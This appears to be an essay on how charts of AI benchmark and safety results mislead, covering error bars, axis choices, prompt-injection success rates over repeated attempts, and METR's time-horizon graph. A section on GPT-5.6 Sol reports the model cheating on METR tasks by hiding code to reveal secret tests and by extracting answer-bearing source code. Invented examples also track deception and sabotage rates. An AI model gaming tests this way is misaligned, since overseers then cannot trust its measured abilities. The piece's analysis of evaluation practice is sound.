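A logarithmic axis is the right choice when values cover a wide range. If one model uses 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per task and another uses 100,000, the first value will be almost invisible on an ordinary axis. A logarithmic axis also helps readers see whether growth is speeding up or slowing down, because a quantity that doubles every six months follows a straight line on it.

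However, a logarithmic axis can make large absolute changes look small. The imaginary company's model B halved the failure rate for harmful requests, from 4% to 2%, and raised the rate for deception in coding from 16% to 24%. On an ordinary axis, the rise for deception is four times as long as the fall for harmful requests. On a logarithmic axis, the fall is 1.7 times as long as the rise, because the rate for harmful requests changed by a factor of 2 and the rate for deception by a factor of 1.5. But per 1,000 items of each kind, B would answer 20 fewer harmful requests and give 80 more false accounts of its code.

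Bars work poorly on logarithmic axes. The axis has no zero, so the designer has to start the bars at an arbitrary value. If the bars start at 1%, a bar for 4% is twice as tall as a bar for 2%, but if they start at 0.1%, it is only 23% taller. Dots avoid this problem because readers compare positions instead of lengths.

### A complaint about the Opus 4.8 system card

According to a machine-written summary of a Reddit post, someone complained that Anthropic used a logarithmic chart near page 195 of the Claude Opus 4.8 system card to make a capability gain look smaller. This would be a serious charge, because a developer might want regulators or safety researchers to think a more capable model differs less from its predecessor than it does.

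The chart that fits the description, on page 196, shows the share of tasks that Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 solved on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, at different levels of reasoning effort. In the caption, Anthropic describes only the average number of output tokens per task as being on a log scale, so the log scale can't make the gain in the pass rate look smaller.

The complaint looks mistaken, at least for this chart. Anthropic doesn't play the gain down in words either. In the same caption, it says that Opus 4.8 at minimum effort matches the best result of Opus 4.7, which needed maximum effort. A table two pages earlier gives the headline scores, 69.2% and 64.3%, and the section on autonomy risks near the start of the card describes the new model as moderately more capable than the old one. Anthropic also advertises the improvement over Opus 4.7 in a table in its launch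 post. SWE-bench Pro is a coding test in the capabilities chapter, not one of the card's safety measures. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, reads the figure simply as a chart of effort against results.

The logarithmic axis can hide how many more tokens each further gain takes. Anthropic published a similar chart for Opus 4.5 with an ordinary token axis, and Kellogg gives approximate values from it. Opus 4.5 solved 75% of tasks with 4,000 tokens, 78% with 6,000 and 81% with 12,000. The first three-point gain took 2,000 more tokens and the second took 6,000 more, so on an ordinary axis the line is a third as steep in the second step. On a logarithmic axis it would be almost 60% as steep, and the falling returns would look milder. A customer who pays by the token might therefore underestimate what the last few points cost.

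Anthropic still had a reasonable case for the logarithmic axis in the Opus 4.8 card. It separates the low-effort points, which an ordinary axis could squeeze together, and it suits readers who want to know the effect of doubling the tokens.

### Reversed axes and mixed directions

A reversed axis has its lowest values at the top. If the imaginary company plotted its jailbreak failures on one, the line from 20% to 26% would slope down, and many readers would think the problem was shrinking. Pandey and colleagues call this effect reversal, as distinct from exaggeration.

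Reversed axes have legitimate uses, such as charts of rank, where people expect first place at the top. The Opus 4.8 card includes FrontierSWE, a test that ranks models on 17 very long engineering problems. Opus 4.8 has an average rank of 2.74 and Opus 4.7 has 4.15. Higher is better for the pass rates a page earlier, but lower is better for ranks, so ordinary bars would give the best model the shortest bar.

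Launch posts often mix charts where higher is better with charts where lower is better. In the Opus 4.5 post, taller bars are better in the coding chart, but Willison describes the chart of prompt-injection attacks as having "lower is better" in its subtitle and an axis from 0 to 100. A reader moving between the two charts has to adjust to a different scale as well as the opposite direction. If the charts are equally tall, one percentage point takes up about eight times as much height in the coding chart as in the prompt-injection chart.

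A publisher could turn every failure rate into a success rate, so that higher is always better. The chart would then show model A resisting 80% of jailbreaks and model B 74%. This makes the decline look smaller, because B's success rate is only 7.5% lower than A's, while its failure rate is 30% higher. The gap between these two percentages is much larger when failures are rare. If a model's rate of safe responses falls from 99.8% to 99.6%, its failure rate doubles, but a chart of success rates hardly shows the change.

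### Doublings near zero

A doubling of the failure rate can be hard to see even on a chart that shows failures instead of successes. Suppose a model's rate of some dangerous behaviour rises from 0.2% to 0.4%, and a company uses the model for a million conversations a day. The number of dangerous conversations rises from 2,000 to 4,000 a day. On a chart 10 centimetres tall with an axis from 0 to 100%, the line rises by 0.2 millimetres, which is probably less than its own thickness. Readers will see a flat line at the bottom and conclude that nothing has changed.

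A logarithmic axis from 0.01% to 100% would raise the line by about 7.5 millimetres, but it cannot show a failure rate of zero, and a good model may well have no failures on several tests. A linear axis from 0 to 1% is often simpler. It would raise the line by two centimetres and could still show zero.

The lie factor would be 1 for both the chart that ends at 100% and the one that ends at 1%. Both start at zero, so in either chart the second bar would be twice as tall as the first, in proportion to the values. A reader can catch the exaggeration in the Opus 4.5 chart by checking where the axis starts, but to notice a hidden doubling, they also have to check where an axis ends.

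## Removing uncertainty and conditions from a figure

Simplification means removing parts of a figure, such as error bars, sample sizes, subgroups or notes on the test setting. The remaining bars look the same without these parts, so readers can easily miss the omission.

An error bar shows how much the score might have changed if the testers had used different items. The number of items lets readers estimate the error bar themselves. Subgroup scores show whether the average describes the cases a reader cares about. Notes on the setting explain what the testers allowed the model, or an attacker, to do.

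### How far chance can move a score

The imaginary company tested model B on 400 prompt-injection items. It could have written a different 400 of the same kind, and B would probably have failed on a slightly different number of them. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For a share p of n items, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the company repeated the whole test many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the interval is about ±3.4 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many tasks.

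Chance affects both sides of a comparison, so the standard error of a difference is larger than that of either score:

√(SE_A² + SE_B²)

For the six tests in the invented data, this gives the following margins.

| Test | Items | Change from A to B, in points | Does the interval include zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 1,000 | −2.0 ± 1.5 | No |
| Jailbreaks | 200 | +6.0 ± 8.2 | Yes |
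| Prompt injection | 400 | −5.0 ± 4.0 | No |
| Fabricated claims | 500 | −1.0 ± 3.6 | Yes |
| Deception in coding | 50 | +8 ± 16 | Yes |
| Sabotage in agent tasks | 40 | +5 ± 11 | Yes |

The data establish that B improved on harmful requests and prompt injection, but not that it declined on jailbreaks, deception or sabotage. Little evidence would support a rival's chart of those three apparent declines.

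But the company can't conclude that nothing got worse. The interval for deception runs from −8 to +24 points, so B might be somewhat more honest than A, or it might give false accounts of its code more than twice as often. If B's true rate were 24% and A's 16%, the company would need about 390 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A chart without error bars or item counts makes the 8-point gap look like an established difference. If the two bars had been equal, the same chart would have seemed to prove that B was no worse, even though 50 items are too few to show that.

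When a chart does include error bars, readers often check whether they overlap, which is too strict a test of whether two scores differ. On prompt injection, A's interval (8.8% to 15.2%) overlaps B's (4.5% to 9.5%), but the interval for the difference excludes zero. For the true rates to be equal, chance would have to have both raised A's score and lowered B's by a lot, which is less likely than either alone. A publisher can avoid the problem by plotting the interval for the difference.

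Readers also need a label that says what the error bars show, because some show one standard error on each side and others show a 95% interval, which is about twice as long. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* recommends 95% intervals as the default, with a bar that fades out towards the 99% and 99.9% limits so that readers don't treat its end as a sharp cutoff.

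### No failures in 40 items

The formula doesn't work when a model never fails during the test, because p = 0 makes the standard error zero, as if the test had proved that the model is perfect.

Suppose B had committed no sabotage in its 40 agent tasks. A model with a true failure rate of p completes 40 independent tasks without a failure with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰, which is 5% when p is 7.2%. By the usual standard, a clean result is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 7%. After n tasks without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, which gives 7.5% here.

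The Opus 4.5 system card reports that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test, but its true failure rate on such requests could still be as high as 2%. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 98.7%, so it presumably failed twice. If two equally safe models had two failures between them, both failures would come from the same model half the time. Anthropic doesn't emphasize the result. It calls the test saturated and plans to write harder cases.

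The usual formula is unreliable for small tests even when there are a few failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, because it tends to understate the uncertainty badly. The margins of ±16 and ±11 in the table are therefore rough and may be too small.

### What a simple error bar leaves out

Statisticians had used these formulas for generations before AI developers paid them much attention. The discussion for language models began in earnest with *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical pool, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool.

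He illustrates the difference this makes with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon wins a mathematics test by 2.5 points, and Dreadnought wins a coding test and a multilingual test by about three points each. Dreadnought looks better overall on a bar chart, but only Galleon's win, on 5,000 questions, is too large to attribute to chance. The coding test has only 164 questions, and the multilingual test has 250 problems that each appear in several languages.

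The multilingual test shows why related items need special treatment. It has 2,500 items, but a model that can't solve a problem in French will often fail on the German version too. Ten versions of one problem therefore provide less evidence than ten separate problems. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

√(SE² + (1/n²) Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items from the same group. If related items tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With real results from Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error on the multilingual test from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

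The margin of error is also harder to judge when testers repeat prompts. Anthropic ran 49 malicious prompts ten times each on Opus 4.5 in its coding tool, and the model refused 77.8% of the time without extra mitigations. If the ten answers to each prompt were unrelated, the margin would be about ±3.7 points. If they always agreed, the test would amount to 49 items, and the margin would be about ±11.6 points. The true margin probably lies between the two. The system card's table gives only the percentage.

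Scores also vary from run to run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate office software, includes an expense-claim task on which one model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in 12 configurations, ten times each. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice. The runs diverged early, often within the first few percent of the text, and the models then followed different plans. All three were open-weight models that score well below today's leaders, whose scores may vary less.

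The simple formula already allows for most of this variation, provided the model answers each item once. For a configuration that averaged 31.4%, the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, while the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.0. But the formula doesn't allow for a publisher picking the best result. If a model performed equally well under six settings and its scores varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of six independent runs would on average be about 1.9 points too high.

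A publisher can also make the opposite mistake and calculate error bars only from repeated runs on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a true-or-false test with 100 questions, on which one model always gets 50 right and another always gets 52. Their scores never change between runs, so these error bars would have zero length. Yet a new set of 100 questions could easily put the first model ahead.

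Grader error is the hardest kind to see. If a grader wrongly marked 2% of safe answers as failures, even a perfect model would appear to fail on 2% of harmful requests, which is model B's entire failure rate on that test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three AI judges marked 141 answers to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 17%. In this application and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the paper's corrected ones.

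Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges differ in general, but the judge-related share stayed above two-thirds whichever one Messing dropped. Adding test items doesn't fix the problem, because the same judge marks all of them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings of the grading prompt would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost. Differences between judges may affect a comparison of two models less than a single score, because a judge who is equally harsh on both models mostly preserves the gap between them.

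Even a perfect confidence interval accounts only for random variation. If a sabotage test consists of unrealistic tasks, using 10,000 of them will produce a very short error bar, but customers will learn little from the result.

### Comparing models on the same items

When two models attempt the same items, a developer can often shrink the margin without running any more tests. Some items are harder than others, and a sample with many hard ones lowers both scores together. Subtracting one model's result from the other's, item by item, removes much of this shared luck. The standard error of the difference becomes

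√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the models' results. According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), r is between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests.

On the jailbreak test, A failed on 40 of the 200 items and B on 52. Suppose both models failed on 32 of the items, only A failed on eight, and only B failed on 20. The correlation between their results is then about 0.6, and pairing the results by item gives a change from A to B of +6.0 ± 5.1 points instead of +6.0 ± 8.2. The company now has reasonable evidence that B is easier to jailbreak. If the failures had overlapped only as much as expected by chance, pairing would not have changed the margin of error.

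The chart would show bars at 20% and 26% in either case, with the same separate error bars. Readers can't calculate the paired margin from a published chart, because it depends on which items each model failed. A company that copies a rival's score from the rival's website can't calculate the margin either, because it has no item-level results for that model.

Pairing works best when combined with averaging several answers to each question. Wang uses the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, and models that get about half of them right. With one answer per question and no pairing, a gap between their scores has to reach 11 points to pass the usual test of significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and adding averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

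Averaging repeated answers removes only part of the uncertainty, though. Miller considers a test whose questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Averaging four answers per question halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Anthropic averaged five attempts per task for Opus 5's Frontier-Bench score, which made the score steadier, but it would still be uncertain if the set of tasks were small.

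### Practice since 2024

Developers have adopted Miller's advice only in part. *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (EvalEval Coalition, August 2025) noted a complaint that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.1 had no error bars. Nine months earlier, Miller, an Anthropic researcher, had criticised the habit of bolding the highest score without testing whether the lead was significant.

Anthropic printed the best scores in bold in the November 2025 system card for Opus 4.5, but noted in the captions that the bold type ignores the margin of error. A passage on social bias describes the results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 as similar and well within the margin of error. The two tables beside it don't give that margin, so readers can't do much with the warning in the captions.

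Research on the subject has grown quickly in 2026. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe a statistical model that estimates each item's difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired comparison from two models to many. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check that publishers could easily copy. The check compares two samples from the same model, so any gap between them must come from chance.

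Reporting has changed more slowly. *evalci* (2026), which describes a free software library for calculating these intervals, states that the literature has largely reported scores without error bars. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and names two that report intervals for the choice of items, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. None of the ten separates out the effect of prompts or of randomness in the answers. METR includes intervals in its time-horizon charts, which shows that a developer could include them in a headline figure.

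Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals have the item-level results for their own models, and the library can compute an interval from those alone. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for leaving out the simplest error bars, though it is a better excuse for not repeating long agent tasks dozens of times or hiring several judges.

### How an error bar can mislead

Publishers have one respectable reason to leave error bars out, which is that many readers misunderstand them.

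People often confuse uncertainty about an average with variation between individual cases. Suppose models E and F each complete 400 coding tasks. E takes 60 minutes on average and F takes 54, and for both models the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The interval for each average is only about ±2 minutes, so a chart would show two short error bars with a clear gap between them. But a single task could easily take either model between 30 and 90 minutes. If each model does one randomly chosen task, F finishes in less time only about 58% of the time.

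*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) compared two ways of showing the results of a treatment. Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty about the average. Others saw prediction intervals, which show the range of individual outcomes. Those who saw confidence intervals overestimated the effect and were willing to pay more for the treatment.

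In a second experiment, Hofman and colleagues found that rescaling the axis reduced people's errors, but prediction intervals and an animation showing one possible outcome after another reduced them more. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three follow-up experiments showing that even experts confuse the two kinds of uncertainty.

Neither group used AI test results. A prediction interval makes little sense for a single item that a model either passes or fails, so the finding matters more for measures such as time, cost or the number of steps a task takes. It also suggests that large tests of any kind may mislead readers into thinking that the model with the higher average will almost always do better, because the intervals for the averages shrink as the number of items grows.

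Showing an average as a bar can also mislead readers about the underlying data. In *Bar Graphs Depicting Averages are Perceptually Misinterpreted*, Newman and Scholl (2012) showed people a bar for an average and asked how likely a particular data point was. People tended to rate points inside the bar as more likely than points the same distance above its top. They seem to treat the bar as a container for the data, although only its top edge means anything.

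If readers treat error bars the same way, they will see B's 7% for prompt injection and find a true rate of 5% more believable than one of 9%, although the data support both about equally. This would make a model look better than it should on a chart of failures and worse than it should on a chart of successes. This is an extrapolation, because Newman and Scholl asked about individual data points, not the true average. A dot with a line through it would avoid the problem, because there would be no bar for values to fall inside.

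Some readers may ignore the interval. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested eight ways of displaying uncertainty and found that when a design emphasises averages, people may overlook the uncertainty and judge the size of an effect by the distance between the averages. Thick coloured bars with thin grey error bars strongly emphasise averages.

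These experiments support improving the display of error bars more than removing them. A reader who misunderstands an interval may still learn what it means, and a more expert reader can use it to correct a first impression. If the figure omits both the interval and the number of items, neither reader can judge the uncertainty from it. When space is tight, a publisher can print "50 items" under the bar, which takes less room than an error bar and doesn't cause the same mistakes.

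### One attack or a hundred

The notes on the test setting matter most when the test is an attack, because an attacker who fails can try again. As with pass@5, if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 5% of single attempts to attack a model succeed, 40% of attackers who try ten times will succeed, as will more than 99% of those who try a hundred times. A reported rate of 5% may therefore describe a model that any patient attacker can defeat, even though the number looks small.

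A chart in Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4.5 shows how the success rate of prompt-injection attacks grows. The security company Gray Swan ran the benchmark, using attacks it had selected from a public competition because they worked on several models. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) gives the success rates from the chart. All five models had extended thinking switched on, so they reasoned at length before they acted.

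| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

Anthropic could have published only the one-attempt results, and every number would have been correct. Opus 4.5 would have seemed to resist more than 95% of attacks, and readers would not have known that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds more often than not. Its advantage over Gemini 3 Pro would also have looked bigger, because attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeed 2.7 times as often as on Opus 4.5 with one attempt, but only about 1.5 times as often with 100. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also swap ranks. They are practically level with one attempt, but GPT-5.1 is about four points safer with 100.

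Anthropic published results for all three attempt counts, which let readers reach a less flattering conclusion than its own. Willison accepts that Opus 4.5 is a clear improvement, but he infers from the chart that one attempt in 20 still works and that an attacker who gets ten attempts succeeds a third of the time. He concludes that developers should design applications assuming that a motivated attacker will get through.

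Readers could not have worked out the other columns from the first. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% rate would grow to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. This calculation gives rates that are too high because some targets are much easier to attack than others.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that testers attack two models in 100 scenarios, and 5% of single attempts succeed against each. Attacks on model G have a 5% chance of success in every scenario, while attacks on model H succeed half the time in ten scenarios and never in the other 90. A chart of single attempts would show identical bars for the two models, but after 100 attempts per scenario, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 99 scenarios against G and only ten against H.

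The relevant number of attempts depends on the threat. The rate for one attempt suits a user whose agent happens to open a single malicious page. An attacker targeting a particular company can keep trying, so that company needs the rates for many attempts. A criminal who plants instructions on a popular page can reach many agents with a single attack. If 1,000 agents like Opus 4.5 read the page and the benchmark's 4.7% rate applied to them, about 47 would follow the instructions.

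Attackers can also learn from their failures. The benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, but for other results in the system card, Anthropic used Gray Swan's Shade tool, which adapts its attacks to the model. In coding, without extended thinking or added safeguards, Shade's success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 0.7% on the first attempt to 17.5% with 200 attempts. The title or axis label of a single-bar chart would need to include at least the number of attempts and whether the attacker adapted.

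### Averages that hide a weak spot

An average over different kinds of items can hide a weakness in the same way. Model B failed on 7% of the prompt-injection items overall, but in the breakdown used earlier it failed on about 6% of the web pages and 16% of the emails. A customer who buys the model to sort email needs the figure for emails.

In a test reported in the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic let Shade attack the model 200 times while the model operated a computer without added safeguards. Attacks succeeded 28.6% of the time with standard thinking and never with extended thinking. A combined figure of 14.3% would hide this difference and describe neither mode. The launch chart covers only models with extended thinking, so customers who switch it off to save time or money can't assume that the chart's numbers apply to them.

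Anthropic's table separates the two modes but doesn't give the number of scenarios. There were probably only 14, because all of the table's percentages for 200 attempts are multiples of one-fourteenth. If so, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. Attacks on Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded 85.7% of the time without the safeguards and 92.9% with them. With 14 scenarios, that gap would be just one scenario, so the safeguards probably didn't make the model easier to attack.

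Subgroups need error bars even more than averages do, because each contains only part of the data. B's 16% on emails comes from 50 items and has a margin of about ±10 points, so the gap between emails and web pages could just barely be due to chance. A company that splits its results into 20 independent subgroups and tests each at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks unusual when nothing is wrong. It can therefore reasonably leave some subgroups out of a chart, but not one that it had good reason to worry about before the test, such as email for a model sold as an office assistant. It should collect more data on such a group. With about 320 emails instead of 50, it could measure a failure rate of 16% to within four points.

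## What a reader misses who sees only the graphic

A customer who wants model B's failure rate on emails can look for it in the company's report, but someone who has only a screenshot of the chart is limited to what the image shows.

### What a reader can recover from an image

Suppose the screenshot shows model B's jailbreak result as a bar with a 95% error bar and no printed number.

| What the reader may want to know | Can the reader get it from the image alone? |
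|---|---|
| Exact value | Roughly, by measuring against the axis |
| Sample size | Sometimes, from a labelled error bar |
| Test setting | No |
| Definition of the measure | No, beyond the words on the axis |
| Results the publisher didn't plot | No |
| The publisher's own caveats | Only if they are inside the figure |

A reader can measure a plotted value with a ruler. On a chart 10 centimetres tall with an axis from 0 to 100%, one millimetre represents one percentage point, so the reading for a value of 26% will be exact or very close. A ruler gives a less precise reading on a logarithmic axis. If a chart of the same height runs from one second to 30 hours, one millimetre near the 12-hour mark represents almost an hour and a half.

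To get the sample size, the reader can turn the formula for the 95% interval around. If p is the score and m is the length of the error bar on one side, then

n ≈ p(1 − p) × (1.96/m)²

A reader who measures m as 6 points will estimate 205 items, close to the true 200. This works only if the model attempted each item once, the company used the simple formula, and the reader knows what the error bar shows. A reader who takes it for one standard error will estimate 53 items. Percentages sometimes reveal the number of items too, as with the multiples of one-fourteenth in the Opus 4.5 system card.

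A reader who measures the bar still can't tell whether the attackers tried once or a hundred times, or whether the company ran five other tests.

A missing axis definition may mislead readers the most, because they can guess a meaning from the axis label and are less likely to notice that they need a definition. Many people have misread a graph by the testing organisation METR in this way.

### What a point on METR's graph means

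METR's graph plots the "time horizon" of AI models, in units of time, against their release dates. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* calls the graph an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors.

METR proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable times. METR then runs a model on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that relates its success to the length of the task. The curve has two parameters and can take the form

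P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. A point at four hours therefore means the model would complete about half of its attempts at METR-style tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

The "half" in a time horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a two-hour horizon might therefore complete a particular two-hour job every time,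 or never.

### What people take it to mean

The horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace, with a 50% success rate. Because the axis is in hours, many people read a point as the length of time a model can work on its own, but the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. In January 2026 METR published a note by one of the paper's main authors that corrects this and several other misreadings.

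Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, according to the note, because failure has serious consequences or is hard to detect. Readers therefore also can't assume, as many do, that people can hand over any task shorter than the horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and β is 1. By the formula, it would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks but reach 98% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. The 10-minute figure only illustrates the shape of the curve, since METR has too few tasks to measure such high reliability.

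A 50% success rate can still be valuable if the model's work is quick to check, but the graph doesn't show how long checking takes. Suppose a person needs four hours for a task, and a model gets it right half the time. If the person spends 20 minutes checking the model's work and redoes the failures, they spend 2 hours 20 minutes on average. If checking takes three hours, the average is five hours, and the person would have finished sooner without the model.

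The dots also look more exact than they are. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the top of the range is about 11 times the bottom. The note's author has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

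METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, found these limits by hovering over the model's dot on METR's web page, which a reader can't do with a screenshot. The dot lay above the earlier trend, and many people took it as a sign that progress was speeding up. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

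That dot has also moved. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, reports that in February METR announced a horizon of more than 14 hours for Anthropic's latest model. METR corrected an error on 3 March, which probably explains why Lee gives 12 hours a month later. Copies of the February graph still show the dot in its old position. The values also depend on the set of tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a new set in January, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most changed somewhat, though they generally stayed within the earlier intervals.

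The axis label doesn't show what kind of work the hours refer to, either. METR applied the same method to tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, the hours are for someone new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

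The highest dot on METR's graph may not belong to the best model. METR warns readers not to treat the graph as a complete record, and a copy of its page from August 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

Sceptics misread the graph too. Its axis is logarithmic, so an ordinary axis would make the rise look steeper and steeper. One person who commented under an article about the graph had this backwards, claiming that an ordinary axis would turn the steep rise into steady, incremental gains.

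### One model, three horizons

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and calculated its time horizon in three ways, but could not settle on a value to plot (METR, 2026). Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. On some tasks, it revealed information about the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. On another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

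| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The first value would put Sol level with Opus 4.6, and the third would put it more than 20 times higher. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the cheating also removed METR's data on several of the long tasks that would have shown Sol's limit.

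Each treatment can be defended. An employer could reasonably count cheating as a failure, because a model that steals the answer hasn't done the work. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks.

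If METR had plotted its standard value, readers would have seen an ordinary dot and not learned that Sol cheated at a record rate, which matters at least as much for safety as the horizon does. A graph also has no room for METR's disclosure that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

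### Whether to blame the graph or its readers

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the human times behind the measure are close to worthless. He estimates that METR had about three successful attempts per task, from people it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most would not get, so they often had a reason to work slowly. On a set of jobs from METR's own code, its maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired. Witkin also points out that in the 2025 paper no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which were most like real work.

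METR agrees on its web page that the human times are probably longer than an expert would need in an ordinary job. The usual defence is that this doesn't affect the trend. If every human time is five times too long, a five-hour horizon is really one hour, but the horizon still doubles just as often. Witkin replies that the errors may not be uniform. Experts might save a far larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones, which would make the true trend flatter.

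*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests part of this dispute with METR's data, carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The intervals for individual models grew by 14%, much less than Witkin's argument would suggest. But an error that affected all the human times alike could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. ErnestScribbler could not check from the data whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. The analysis is a blog post and AI wrote most of its code, so it needs checking, but the code is public.

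In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty grows steadily with human time. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on the graph. Fithian recommends reading the horizons alongside plots that show how well human time predicts difficulty for models.

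Other writers mostly blame the audience. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists use the graph to claim that machines with general human ability are close, while others use it as evidence that catastrophe is approaching, though METR measured neither. Thompson thinks that METR's staff are doing their earnest best and that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims about AI progress, wrote with Ernest Davis in *The latest AI scaling graph* that posts on social media made claims about tasks in general but METR's paper did not.

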